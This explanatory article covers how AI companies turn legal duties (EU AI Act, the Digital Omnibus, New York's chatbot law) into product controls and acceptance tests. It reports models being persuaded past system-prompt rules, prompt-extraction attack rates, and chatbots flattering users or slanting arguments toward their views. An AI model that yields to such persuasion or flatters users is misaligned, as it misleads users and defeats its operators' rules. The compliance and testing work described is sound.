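# How AI companies turn legal obligations into product controls that last and stay usable

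## Legal duties on generative AI products and the parts of a product that can enforce them

Generative AI products produce text, images, audio or video at a user's request. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT and photo apps with an AI editing button. Laws in several places now govern what these products may produce, whom they must protect and what they must disclose. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. In the United States, twelve states have passed laws on "companion chatbots", roughly those that keep up an ongoing, human-like conversation, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

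To comply with these laws, a company has to turn each duty into a control, which is any part of a product that enforces a rule, such as a filter, an age check, a disabled feature, or a refusal that the model learned in training. The right control depends first on what the duty requires.

### Five kinds of duty

The simplest legal duty is a ban on producing certain content. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. One of its amendments bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented. To comply, a product has to detect the forbidden material regardless of who asks for it or how they phrase the request.

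Other duties concern the user rather than the content. Colorado's chatbot law, which takes effect in 2027, requires companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate a user's age, which filters on words or pictures are not built to do. Adults bear the burden too, because the company cannot know who is a child before checking.

All twelve state laws require companies to respond to danger by running a protocol that detects expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to crisis services. California's law is already in force. A chatbot can comply with a ban by refusing a request, but it can breach this duty if it declines to discuss suicide or self-harm without referring the user to crisis services.

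Other duties require companies to disclose or mark. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in synthetic content. These duties cover harmless and harmful output alike, so enforcing them requires few judgements about what a user intends, and the hard part is technical.

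Finally, some duties require a company to follow a process. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, the largest platforms must assess the risks they create, reduce them and undergo audits. According to a recital of the Omnibus (an explanatory paragraph before the binding articles), regulators should also start with this work when they assess an AI system inside such a platform. A careless or missing assessment breaches a duty of this kind, but no single chatbot answer does. The product still has to supply records and test results as evidence.

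Statutes often combine these kinds of duties. A typical state chatbot law requires disclosure, a crisis protocol and extra protection for minors, so a company that relies on a content filter alone will have addressed perhaps a third of its duties under that law.

### What applies on 6 December 2026

The Omnibus also delayed the AI Act's heaviest requirements, which apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and education (Annex III), or AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (Annex I). According to the law firm Cooley, the Annex III requirements moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I requirements from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities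 that would check it.

An ordinary chatbot or image generator usually falls outside both groups, so the delay gives its maker little relief. The transparency duties in Article 50 still apply from 2 August 2026, except that systems already on the market before that day get four extra months to comply with the machine-readable marking requirement. The Omnibus also added the ban on sexual images, which has no exemption for older systems. The Commission had not proposed this ban; it was added during the negotiations at the European Parliament's initiative, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

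The Omnibus dates in the table come from the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law. The dates for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products, come from the consolidated Act as it appears in *Article 113* and in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The state laws come from Tobey and colleagues' list of 1 September 2026.

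| Start date | Duty | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: the original list of banned practices | Applies |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties on makers of general-purpose models | Applies; models on the market before this date have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: telling people they are dealing with an AI, labelling deepfakes, marking the output of new systems | Applies |
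| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: marking the output of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Applies, since four days ago |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images | Applies, since four days ago |
| Before September 2026 | Chatbot laws in New York, California and Hawaii | Apply |
| During 2027 | Chatbot laws in nine more states | Not yet |
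| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk requirements, Annex III | Not yet |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk requirements, Annex I | Not yet |

Under the postponement, a high-risk system that is on the market before its new date has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cobalt points out that the regulation leaves open which changes count as significant. A company that replaces the underlying model twice a year therefore cannot be sure how long its exemption will last.

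### Provider and deployer

Most duties in the AI Act fall on either providers or deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. Someone who uses AI to make pictures at home for fun is neither. That changes if the hobby starts to bring in regular income, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

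A laboratory that sells its own chatbot is clearly a provider, and a bank that puts that finished chatbot on its website is clearly a deployer. But many companies rent a model from a laboratory and build something of their own around it, and they are often providers without realizing it. Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird works through two examples in Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice*. In one, a company connects a thin interface to a finished chatbot and passes messages back and forth. It has developed nothing new, so it is a deployer. In the other, a company builds an automated workflow with its own purpose, guardrails and a search function over internal documents, and calls a rented model as one of several steps. That appears to be a new system, which makes the company its provider even if only its own staff use it. Most real systems fall between these two examples,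 and Belitz gives no clear rule for classifying them.

Whether a company is a provider or a deployer decides which controls it has to build. Article 50 requires the provider to design the notice telling people they are talking to an AI and to mark output in a machine-readable way. The deployer must label deepfakes in a way people can see or hear, and cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark instead. Under the new ban on sexual images, a provider breaks the law if it releases a system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards, whereas a deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. An advertising agency that makes lawful pictures with a poorly safeguarded image generator therefore does not violate the ban, and does not have to build the missing filter.

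Compliance is harder when the company that owes a duty does not control the part of the product that could fulfil it. A system and the model inside it may come from different providers, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that each provider can have its own obligations. For example, a firm that sells a writing assistant built on another company's model must provide machine-readable marks on the text, but it cannot alter the model that generates that text. It may rely on the model provider's marks if they meet the legal standard, but it must verify this through documentation and its own testing. Belitz writes, "Reliance is permitted; responsibility is not transferable." Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

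Ownership of the model also affects who supervises an AI system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for supervising most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also oversees AI systems inside the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems.

### One message on its way through a product

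Suppose a company sells a study-help chatbot under its own name and rents the model from an AI lab. A fifteen-year-old types, "Failed again. I don't want to be here any more." Before a reply appears, the message passes through several parts of the product, each of which can hold a control. The order varies and some products leave parts out, but the following arrangement is common.

The *account check* looks up the service's records on the logged-in user, such as age, country and past violations, and selects their version of the product. In this case it loads the settings for teenagers. It runs before the user types anything, so it does not assess what the message means.

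The software then places the *system prompt* in front of the message. This is a set of standing instructions, such as "help with schoolwork", "never claim to be human" and "treat signs of distress seriously". The company running the service writes them, and users do not normally see them. Models usually follow these instructions, but they are only text that the model receives along with everything else, and a persistent user can sometimes get round them.

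The *input classifier* comes next. A classifier is a model, often a small one, that scores content for one kind of problem. The student's second sentence is hard to classify because "here" may mean the school. If the score passes a set level, the software can stop the message, send it to a more restricted model, or let it through with an instruction to include a crisis line.

The *model* writes the answer. The laboratory controls it through training, which teaches it to decline some requests and handle others with care. An *output classifier* then scores the model's output. Many chatbots display text while the model is still producing it, so the classifier may have to cut an answer off partway. An image generator can hold back the picture until the check is complete.

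The *interface* is everything the user sees and can press. It includes the notice that this is an AI, the card with the crisis line's number and the button for reporting a bad answer. Leaving out a feature can also help enforce a rule. For example, if a chatbot doesn't accept photo uploads, users can't easily use it to edit a photograph of a classmate. Last, the *log* records the message, the scores, the action taken and the version of each part that was running. Staff use it to spot abuse and, after a complaint, to reconstruct what happened.

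Recital 12 of the Omnibus has a similar list of suggested measures for the ban on sexual images: refusal training, safe prompt design, guardrails on prompts, content filters, limits on use, abuse detection and a channel for reports. It also includes cleaning the model's training data, a step that comes before any of the parts above. The list is illustrative, so a provider may choose other means.

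In the study-help product, the seller controls the account check, the system prompt, the interface and its own logs, and can add classifiers. The laboratory controls the model's training and any filters it runs on its own servers. If a laboratory publishes a model for anyone to download, only the training is certain to come with it, and whoever runs the copy decides whether to add the other controls. The recital makes some allowance for this, since the corrections a provider must make after misuse have to be reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source.

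### What "stable" and "usable" mean

A control is stable if it behaves the same after updates and when people keep rephrasing requests for forbidden output. Updates are a risk because companies keep changing the parts just described, and a new model or a reworded system prompt can undo a refusal that used to work. For the ban on sexual images, both concerns follow from the legal standard. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material appearing, taking into account foreseeable attempts at circumvention. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. "Sufficiently reduce" implies that some attempts will succeed, so a single failure does not prove a breach, but a filter that stopped working soon after launch would be hard to defend.

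A control is usable if lawful users rarely notice it. If the student only wanted to change schools, a card with a phone number under the reply would be a small intrusion. A locked account or a demand for a passport would be much more intrusive, and the student might reasonably switch to a product with no crisis protocol.

The law does much less to discourage overblocking. The Omnibus leaves plenty of lawful material outside the ban on sexual images, including medical images and clothes try-on apps that have the person's consent, and its recitals describe the prohibition as closely tailored. Yet the article that defines the provider's offence doesn't limit how much lawful material a cautious provider may block. An image editor that rejected every photograph of a person would comply with that article, so any objection would have to come from customers, such as a clothes shop that had paid for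 the editor.

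## Turning a legal sentence into a test a product can pass or fail

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. That phrase is too vague for an engineer to use when deciding whether to release a new version of a chatbot. The engineer needs an acceptance test, a check with a stated pass mark, such as "the chatbot resists at least 92% of these 200 attacks". The Act doesn't specify the pass mark or the attacks, so the company has to choose both and be ready to defend its choices.

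### From the statute to the pass mark

The work starts with reading the whole duty, including its definitions and exceptions, because these determine whether the law covers the product and how much the company has to test. Under the AI Act, for example, a company that builds on a rented model usually doesn't have to document the data the laboratory trained it on. The company relies on the summary the laboratory publishes and documents only what it controls itself, such as the files its chatbot searches. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that technical papers often get this wrong, and that an earlier version of the paper did too.

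Next, the company decides whether the duty is absolute or open-ended. An absolute duty can become a yes-or-no check, such as whether an image carries a machine-readable mark. An open-ended duty uses a word like "appropriate" or "reasonable" without giving a number, so the company has to supply one.

The company then picks something it can measure, which may be quite different from what the law describes. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires companies to examine their data for "possible biases", but there is no single score for bias in a chatbot's advice. Paul and Nandy instead measure eight features of the answers, including how strongly they recommend something, how much they hedge and how often they give exact figures. They keep the request the same, change one detail about the person asking, such as age or income, and compare the answers. When they ran 500 such queries on a financial-type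 advisory chatbot, three of the eight features differed significantly between groups.

A product passes Paul and Nandy's test if no feature shows a statistically significant difference. Small samples rarely show one, so a company could pass by asking fewer questions. The pass mark should therefore include a minimum sample size. The choice of questions matters just as much. Paul and Nandy also tested the safety filter of a marketing text generator, which blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs but let through 34% of misleading claims that were technically true, and a company could report either number.

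The company should set the pass mark before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to set it just below its own score. It then records where the number came from, which alternatives it rejected and which version of the law it used. Before the test is used, lawyers must approve both the measure and the pass mark. An engineer can calculate how often recommendations differ by age, but a lawyer has to judge whether a regulator would accept that as an examination for bias.

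### A pass mark for "appropriate"

Paul and Nandy translated Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, its technical requirements for high-risk systems, into 43 yes-or-no criteria. Software checks each one before a release, at the moment of release or while the product is running, and each check leaves a record that names the relevant article. The simplest criteria only require that something exists. One is met if the laboratory has a machine-readable summary of its training data, whether or not the summary is accurate.

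Robustness needs a number, which they calculate like this:

*pass mark = the larger of (floor) and (claimed baseline − tolerance)*

The baseline is the robustness that the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop from the baseline that the provider declares acceptable. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard.

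In this invented example, a system must resist at least 85% of attacks, and the tolerance is 3 percentage points. Three providers submit systems that each resist 88%.

| Provider | Claimed baseline | Claim minus tolerance | Pass mark | Result at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 94% | 94% | Fails |
| B | 90% | 87% | 87% | Passes |
| C | 80% | 77% | 85% | Passes |

The three systems are equally robust, but only A, whose provider promised the most, fails. That is defensible if the aim is to hold companies to their word, since customers may have chosen A because of its claim. But it is an odd way to read "appropriate levels". The appropriate level of robustness for a system that advises on credit surely depends on the damage an attack could do, which has little to do with the provider's confidence.

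A provider that wants an easy test can make a low claim. It can also make a high one and declare a tolerance of 12 points instead of 3, which also brings A's pass mark down to 85%. Only the floor prevents this, and the official standards that could set the floor are late. For now, the provider also picks the benchmark. Paul and Nandy add a second check that the declared pass mark is no lower than the floor, but the formula never produces a pass mark below the floor, so this check only catches a number typed in by hand.

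The formula's baseline, tolerance and floor all go into the record with their sources, so an assessor who thinks 12 points is too generous can see the figure and object.

Paul and Nandy's own robustness result is hard to interpret. In a test of the advisory chatbot with 200 attacks, the success rate was 23% for extracting the system prompt and 8% for obtaining prohibited advice. They write that both rates "exceeded" the pass mark, but their formula defines the pass mark as a minimum share of attacks resisted. The figures to compare with it are therefore 77% and 92%, and they don't report the pass mark. With the invented floor of 85%, and no higher claim, the chatbot would fail on system prompt extraction and pass on prohibited advice.

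### The comparison with a manual audit

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two deployed products, an advisory chatbot and a marketing generator. The chatbot handled 12,000 queries a day, and they classed it as high-risk under the AI Act's entry on creditworthiness. The generator wrote 3,500 items a day and was subject mainly to the transparency duties. For comparison, a team of lawyers and engineers audited both products by hand.

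The automated checks reproduced all eight of the manual audit's findings on the chatbot and all four on the generator. The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours of labour. The automated one took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing failures the software had flagged.

This is a fairer comparison than the one in the conference abstract of *Governance-as-Code*, which credited the framework with catching 12 failures that documentation tools had missed. Reviewers objected that those tools describe a system and were not meant to enforce anything.

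Even so, the perfect match is limited evidence, because Paul and Nandy don't say whether the auditors worked independently of the people who wrote the criteria, and two teams that read the law the same way will overlook the same things. They acknowledge that they measured "failures" against their own reading of the Act, and that two products is a small sample. The saving in labour is easier to believe, though the 18 hours don't appear to include the time spent writing the 43 criteria.

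They also assumed the original August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems, which the Omnibus has since postponed. They considered three findings serious enough to trigger a penalty. Two of these, the lack of human oversight and the lack of continuous risk management, fall under the postponed articles. The third, the lack of machine-readable marks on the generator's output, falls under Article 50, which already applies.

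### A harder case: "flattery or sycophancy"

Engineers had ways of measuring robustness before the AI Act, but New York has now legislated about something much less familiar, flattery by chatbots. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate Bill S9051B, which bans twelve "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to minors. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and LaCasse notes the short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. One of the twelve bans, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers design features that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", but the bill doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy".

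Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum said that several of the bill's categories raise questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A company with users in New York still has to ship something in January.

The law covers companion apps and any other generative AI that has a natural-language interface and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It applies to every user until the company establishes, with a permitted age check, that the user is not a minor. It exempts a business's internal tools. It also exempts tools for customer service and for research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics.

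The maker of the study-help chatbot from the previous section would be unwise to count on the exemption. Although the chatbot might look like a research tool, it can also respond to a student who writes "I don't want to be here any more". The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version of the bill, objected that the prohibitions would cover educational tools.

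The clause is vaguely worded, but its rule is absolute, with no qualifier such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". A feature is unsafe if it produces such output "at any point" in an interaction, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Unlike the EU's ban on sexual images, the clause makes no allowance for safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the risk. A chatbot that avoids flattery 98% of the time could still break the law in the other 2%. The company needs a pass mark to decide whether to release a version, but meeting it is not in itself a defence.

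Courts often consult dictionaries when a statute leaves a word undefined. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also draws on dictionaries, because researchers had explored sycophancy so little. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) is more useful for a test because it distinguishes echoing a user's false claim from exaggerated praise of the user. A chatbot can do either without the other. Lawyers generally prefer a reading that gives each word in a statute its own meaning, so it makes sense to test "flattery" as excessive praise and "sycophancy" as unwarranted agreement.

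#### Measuring flattery as excess praise

For the first measure, the company could borrow from *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026). Its premise is that the same compliment can be fine for one person and flattery for another. For example, "Great job!" is reasonable when a five-year-old solves a simple sum but excessive when an engineer does.

An AI model reads each sentence of a reply and scores any praise for intensity from 0 to 1. The sum is the observed praise, *P*. The warranted praise, *W*, depends on the quality of the user's contribution, *V*, and the quality one would expect from that person, *E*:

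*W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁ · (V − E))*

*excess praise = P − W, or zero if that is negative*

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, so warranted praise rises when people do better than expected but never goes above α. The researchers fitted α and the two βs to human judgements. They calculate the excess separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then take a weighted sum.

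Suppose α is 1, β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 5. A fifteen-year-old submits an essay of quality 0.5, exactly as expected, so the warranted praise is 0.5. The chatbot gives the essay two compliments with intensities of 0.3 and 0.7, which total 1.0 and exceed the warranted praise by 0.5. If the essay had been much better than expected, at 0.9, the warranted praise would have been 0.88 and the same compliments would have been nearly acceptable.

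The measure agrees with people fairly well. It scored a reply the researchers had judged excessive above one they hadn't about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 acting as a general-purpose judge. When two experienced schoolteachers who knew nothing of the framework labelled replies instead, the figures were 84% and 70%. The teachers agreed only moderately with each other on which replies were flattery (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a company can't expect much precision from its pass mark.

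The measure would wrongly flag much ordinary encouragement. A tutor might praise a struggling pupil's weak paragraph to get the pupil to write another, and Vennemeyer and colleagues note that educational systems for children may intentionally allow more encouragement than systems for professionals. The measure also depends on knowing what to expect of the user. A scripted test can specify this, but a live product would have to estimate it. Another clause of the New York bill restricts the product's use of personal information from earlier sessions.

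The test misses flattery that contains no explicit praise. "I understand why you feel that way" counts as validation rather than praise, so a chatbot that always takes a teenager's side in a quarrel could score zero. A chatbot that never says anything kind could also score zero, because the test doesn't penalize giving a pupil less praise than they deserve.

The choice of test conversations can also determine the result. Human annotators found excessive praise in 1.0% of GPT-5.4's replies on chemistry questions and 49.6% of its replies on moral reasoning. By the automated measure, adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised the model's rate from 7.1% to 15.2%. The test should therefore include teenagers' opinions, poems and arguments with friends, because one made up of chemistry homework would be nearly useless.

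#### Measuring sycophancy as giving way without a reason

The second measure checks whether the chatbot abandons a correct answer under pressure. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, has one rule for replies that move towards the user's view under pressure without new reasons, and another for replies that don't change when the user gives a good reason. A company needs both rules because a chatbot that never changed its mind would pass the first.

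*SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to adolescents' mental health problems, offers a way to run such a test. Clinicians write a scenario, which then branches into matched versions that differ in one thing the teenager does. A simulated teenager has each conversation with the chatbot. A test for sycophancy could have the teenager say "No, you're wrong" in one version and point out a real error in the other. The chatbot should keep its answer in the first and correct it in the second.

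This test would wrongly fail a chatbot that rechecks its work after "Are you sure?" and finds a mistake, unless the company verifies beforehand that the first answer was right. It would also fail a chatbot for harmless concessions on matters of taste. If a student insists that a poem is better without its last line, there may be no correct answer for the chatbot to defend.

It misses any reply that was slanted from the start, because the user has no reason to push back. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants a series of economic decisions and let some of them consult a chatbot. On average, the chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the option the user was already leaning towards than against it. Each argument could be true, and the chatbot need never change its position. The definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) doesn't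 require a factual error, so it would still count such a reply if the reply affirmed the user at the expense of independent judgement.

The slanted advice in that experiment did less harm than most experts had predicted. Participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to the chatbot, probably because they still learned something from it. But the New York clause doesn't require harm, so a company could not use this result as a defence. The experiment also provides little evidence about how slanted advice would affect a lonely fourteen-year-old.

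#### The pass mark, the record and the lawyers

Suppose the company runs 500 scripted conversations for each measure and accepts a failure rate of up to 2%. Ten failures would meet that limit, but the true rate for conversations of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.6%. To be reasonably sure the true rate is under 2%, the company should allow no more than three failures. Even with no failures, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or 6,000 in every million conversations. The company would also need minimum scores for giving deserved encouragement and accepting good corrections, so that a cold or stubborn model can't pass.

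The company should record that it read "flattery" as praise beyond what the user's work deserves, and that it rejected a stricter reading. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design code for chatbots and turns it into 3,147 checks on replies to 969 opening messages. Its flattery rule follows the stricter reading and prohibits any unsolicited praise or compliments, while a separate rule covers deferring to users who are wrong.

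Huang and colleagues found that replies from 26 models broke the flattery rule in 54% of the relevant checks. Vennemeyer and colleagues, who count only excess praise, found it in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues selected messages that tend to provoke violations, but the definitions also conflict. If the five-year-old hadn't asked for an opinion, "Great job!" would fail Huang's test but pass Vennemeyer's. Lawyers should choose between these readings before anyone knows which one the current model passes. They should revisit the choice if the attorney general, who may issue rules under the law, defines the terms.

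### Should software check the law?

This is a lot of work for one clause, and a chatbot company faces hundreds. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that people can't keep doing it by hand. AI systems may combine dozens of models from different suppliers and change constantly, so a manual assessment can be out of date by the time it is finished. It is also expensive. They cite one estimate that complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17% of a system's total cost.

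Marino and Lane propose two connected programs. An "Inspector" examines the system and reports which provision it violates and where. A "Mechanic" makes a repair, for example by removing faulty data or retraining the model, and the cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no violation. Marino and Lane consider it worse for the Inspector to pass a non-compliant system than to fail a compliant one, because nobody will repair a non-compliant system that has passed. Their proposal is a blueprint, and Paul and Nandy present their 43 criteria as the specific checks it lacks.

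A related field, legal alignment, tries to build the law into the AI system's own behaviour. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches: designing systems to follow legal rules, using methods of legal interpretation to guide their decisions, and borrowing legal concepts to address problems of trust and cooperation. Its main argument for using law is legitimacy. In a democracy, legal rules come from public and accountable institutions, whereas companies write most of the rules that models follow today. The paper describes legal alignment as a "lower bound" on good behaviour and says it can't replace regulation of the companies.

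The effect of the New York clause depends heavily on how a model interprets it. If the model follows the wording alone, it might avoid every insincere compliment. If it follows the clause's purpose, it might draw on the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, which links the bill to research on AI companions and their effects on young people. It might then avoid praise that builds attachment to the chatbot but still allow "good work on those fractions". Kolt and colleagues list the method of interpretation among the decisions that designers have to make, so even when the task is automated, someone still makes the legal judgement, but earlier and for every conversation at once.

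The main worry about machine-checkable law is also that people may stop asking whether a test captures the law once a dashboard shows that the product passes. "Flattery" looks very much like a grey area, and Marino and Lane concede that if compliance really has grey areas, the value of their whole project is threatened, because even a benchmark for the Inspector needs experts to agree on the right answers.

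Paul and Nandy respond that a pass certifies only the criteria that someone encoded and is no substitute for legal judgement. They say that recording every choice lets others scrutinise it, which they cannot do when a number is hidden in the code or known only to the auditor. This is a good answer to the charge that automation hides decisions, but it is less convincing on complacency, because they did not test whether anyone reads the records. In their chatbot audit, the 14 hours of human review covered failures that the software had flagged, so it would not have found anything that a check wrongly passed. A company that adopts the method should therefore use some of the 54 hours it saves to have lawyers examine a sample of the passes.

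## Choosing which part of the product enforces the rule

Once a company has an acceptance test, it has to decide which part of its product will enforce the rule. Suppose a study-help chatbot must not reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, and a student asks it for the full text of a pop song. Several controls could stop the chatbot from supplying the lyrics. They differ in how fast the company can change them, what they cost, how they fail and what evidence they leave for a regulator.

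### Training and instructions

The laboratory can train the model to decline such requests. OpenAI now trains its main reasoning models on the text of its safety policies so that they can work out whether a request is allowed. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls this "deliberative alignment". A trained refusal stays with the model wherever it is used and needs no separate check on each message, so it adds little delay or running cost. But changing it means retraining and retesting the model, which usually takes weeks or longer, and a company that rents the model generally can't do it at all.

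Trained refusals are also uneven. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, on deliberately difficult conversations. The model avoided unsafe output in 97% of those about sexual content involving minors, but in only 69% of those about non-violent crime. Further training for another purpose can weaken refusals too. After OpenAI retrained the same model to label content, a job that doesn't involve chatting with users, its score on conversations about self-harm intent fell from 95% to 86%. A company that relies on training can show a regulator scores like these, but it usually has no record of why the model answered a particular request.

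The seller of the study-help chatbot can instead add a line to the system prompt, such as "Summarise song lyrics but do not reproduce them." The change takes minutes to make and applies from the next conversation. Each message then costs slightly more because the model has to process the extra text.

Users can talk a model out of following a rule in its system prompt. OpenAI told two models in the system message never to output a certain phrase, such as "access granted", then tried to trick them into saying it. The larger model resisted 91% of the time and the smaller one 79%. When OpenAI put the ban in the developer message, a separate set of instructions that ranks below the system message, the smaller model's figure dropped to 66%. These models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better, but a rule that must hold every time needs a control that users can't get around by persuading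 the model. The company can show a regulator the exact wording of its system prompt and when it was in use, which proves that it gave the instruction but not that the model obeyed.

### Two kinds of classifier

A classifier works outside the model, so a user who persuades the model to break the rule still has to get past the classifier. To build a traditional one, staff label thousands of examples as violations or acceptable, and the classifier learns to tell them apart without seeing the written rule. OpenAI says these classifiers can perform well and are quick and cheap to run. Collecting the examples is expensive, though, and the expense recurs whenever the rule changes. If the lawyers decide that a student may quote two lines in an essay, staff have to relabel examples and retrain the classifier. It will flag some acceptable messages and miss some violations, and its log will contain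 a score and an action for each message but no explanation.

A classifier that reads a written policy doesn't need retraining when the rule changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which was released in October 2025 and is free to download, takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The policy might read, "Flag any reply with more than two consecutive lines of a song in copyright. Allow summaries and discussion." To raise the limit to four lines, the company changes "two" to "four". OpenAI recommends this method for new or changing risks, for nuanced subjects, and for companies with too few examples to train a good classifier. All three apply to New York's ban on flattery.

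The reasoning takes time and computing power. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger version fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip. Companies that need faster answers can use a smaller version. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool called Safety Reasoner, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and a lot of computing, then adjusts the policy as it learns about the risks.

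OpenAI limits the burden of running Safety Reasoner in two ways. For self-harm and biology, small classifiers first pick out anything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner examines only that. In some other cases, Safety Reasoner checks an answer without delaying it, and OpenAI can step in afterwards. The second method is poorly suited to an absolute ban, because the user may already have the forbidden material before the check finishes.

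Classifiers that read a written policy are easy to change, but their verdicts are harder to trust. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger version scored 46.3%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. This scoring is strict, and a company could check one policy at a time if it paid for more runs. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. It therefore makes sense to start with a written policy and train a dedicated classifier once the rule has settled and the company has collected enough examples.

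OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy, so it is unreliable evidence for a regulator even though it appears to explain each decision. The company should keep the policy, its version number and the verdict as its record, and use the reasoning mainly to look for mistakes.

### Filters, account limits and removing a feature

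A fixed filter compares text with a list. For lyrics, the list could contain the words of protected songs, and the filter could block any reply that repeats fifteen words in a row from one of those songs. Staff can add a song in minutes, the check causes almost no delay, and the log shows which entry matched.

Burt, Maietta and Posniewski write in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that engineers like filters because one set can serve many products without retraining the model. They work for Luminos.AI, a vendor with an interest in selling more elaborate controls. But they are right that filters miss legal risks that depend on context, since a chatbot can give misleading financial advice without using any forbidden words. Even with lyrics, where the forbidden words are known, a filter would miss a translation and might block a student who quotes a chorus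 to discuss it.

Account and regional limits extend the account check by switching off part of the product for some users, as X did with image editing in its chatbot Grok. A company licensed to show lyrics in only some countries could do the same. The setting is quick to change and costs little to run, though the company may lose customers. Users can get round these limits by borrowing an account or disguising their location. A laboratory that rents its model to another company may see only that company's account and know nothing about the person typing. The records are easy to audit, but they show what the company believed about a user, which may be wrong.

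Removing the feature is the most reliable option where possible. It costs nothing to run, and a regulator can confirm it by opening the app. A company can sometimes do it with a single settings change, but a chatbot has no separate lyrics feature to remove. Removal also takes the feature away from lawful users, and it fails if people can still reach the feature through an old version of the app or another company's product.

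### The lyrics agreement

Music publishers including Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over lyrics in the training data and answers of its chatbot, Claude. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. Part of it would have required Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against infringing output. Anthropic agreed to that part, and Judge Eumi Lee signed the agreement as a court order on 2 January 2025.

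Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain the guardrails on its current models and products, and to apply consistent guardrails to text input and output in new ones. Anthropic may change how the guardrails work if the change doesn't "materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". It could therefore replace a filter with a classifier, provided the classifier worked about as well. But the order doesn't describe the guardrails or record how effective they were when the judge signed it. To prove a decline, the publishers would need test results from that time for a fixed set of prompts, and the order doesn't require anyone to keep such results.

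If lyrics get through, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing at any time during the lawsuit. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, and the publishers must cooperate. It must then explain in detail when and how it will address the problem, or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can ask the judge to intervene quickly, and she can enforce the agreement. The order sets no deadline in days, no maximum failure rate and no fixed penalty, so a single leaked verse would normally lead to an investigation first.

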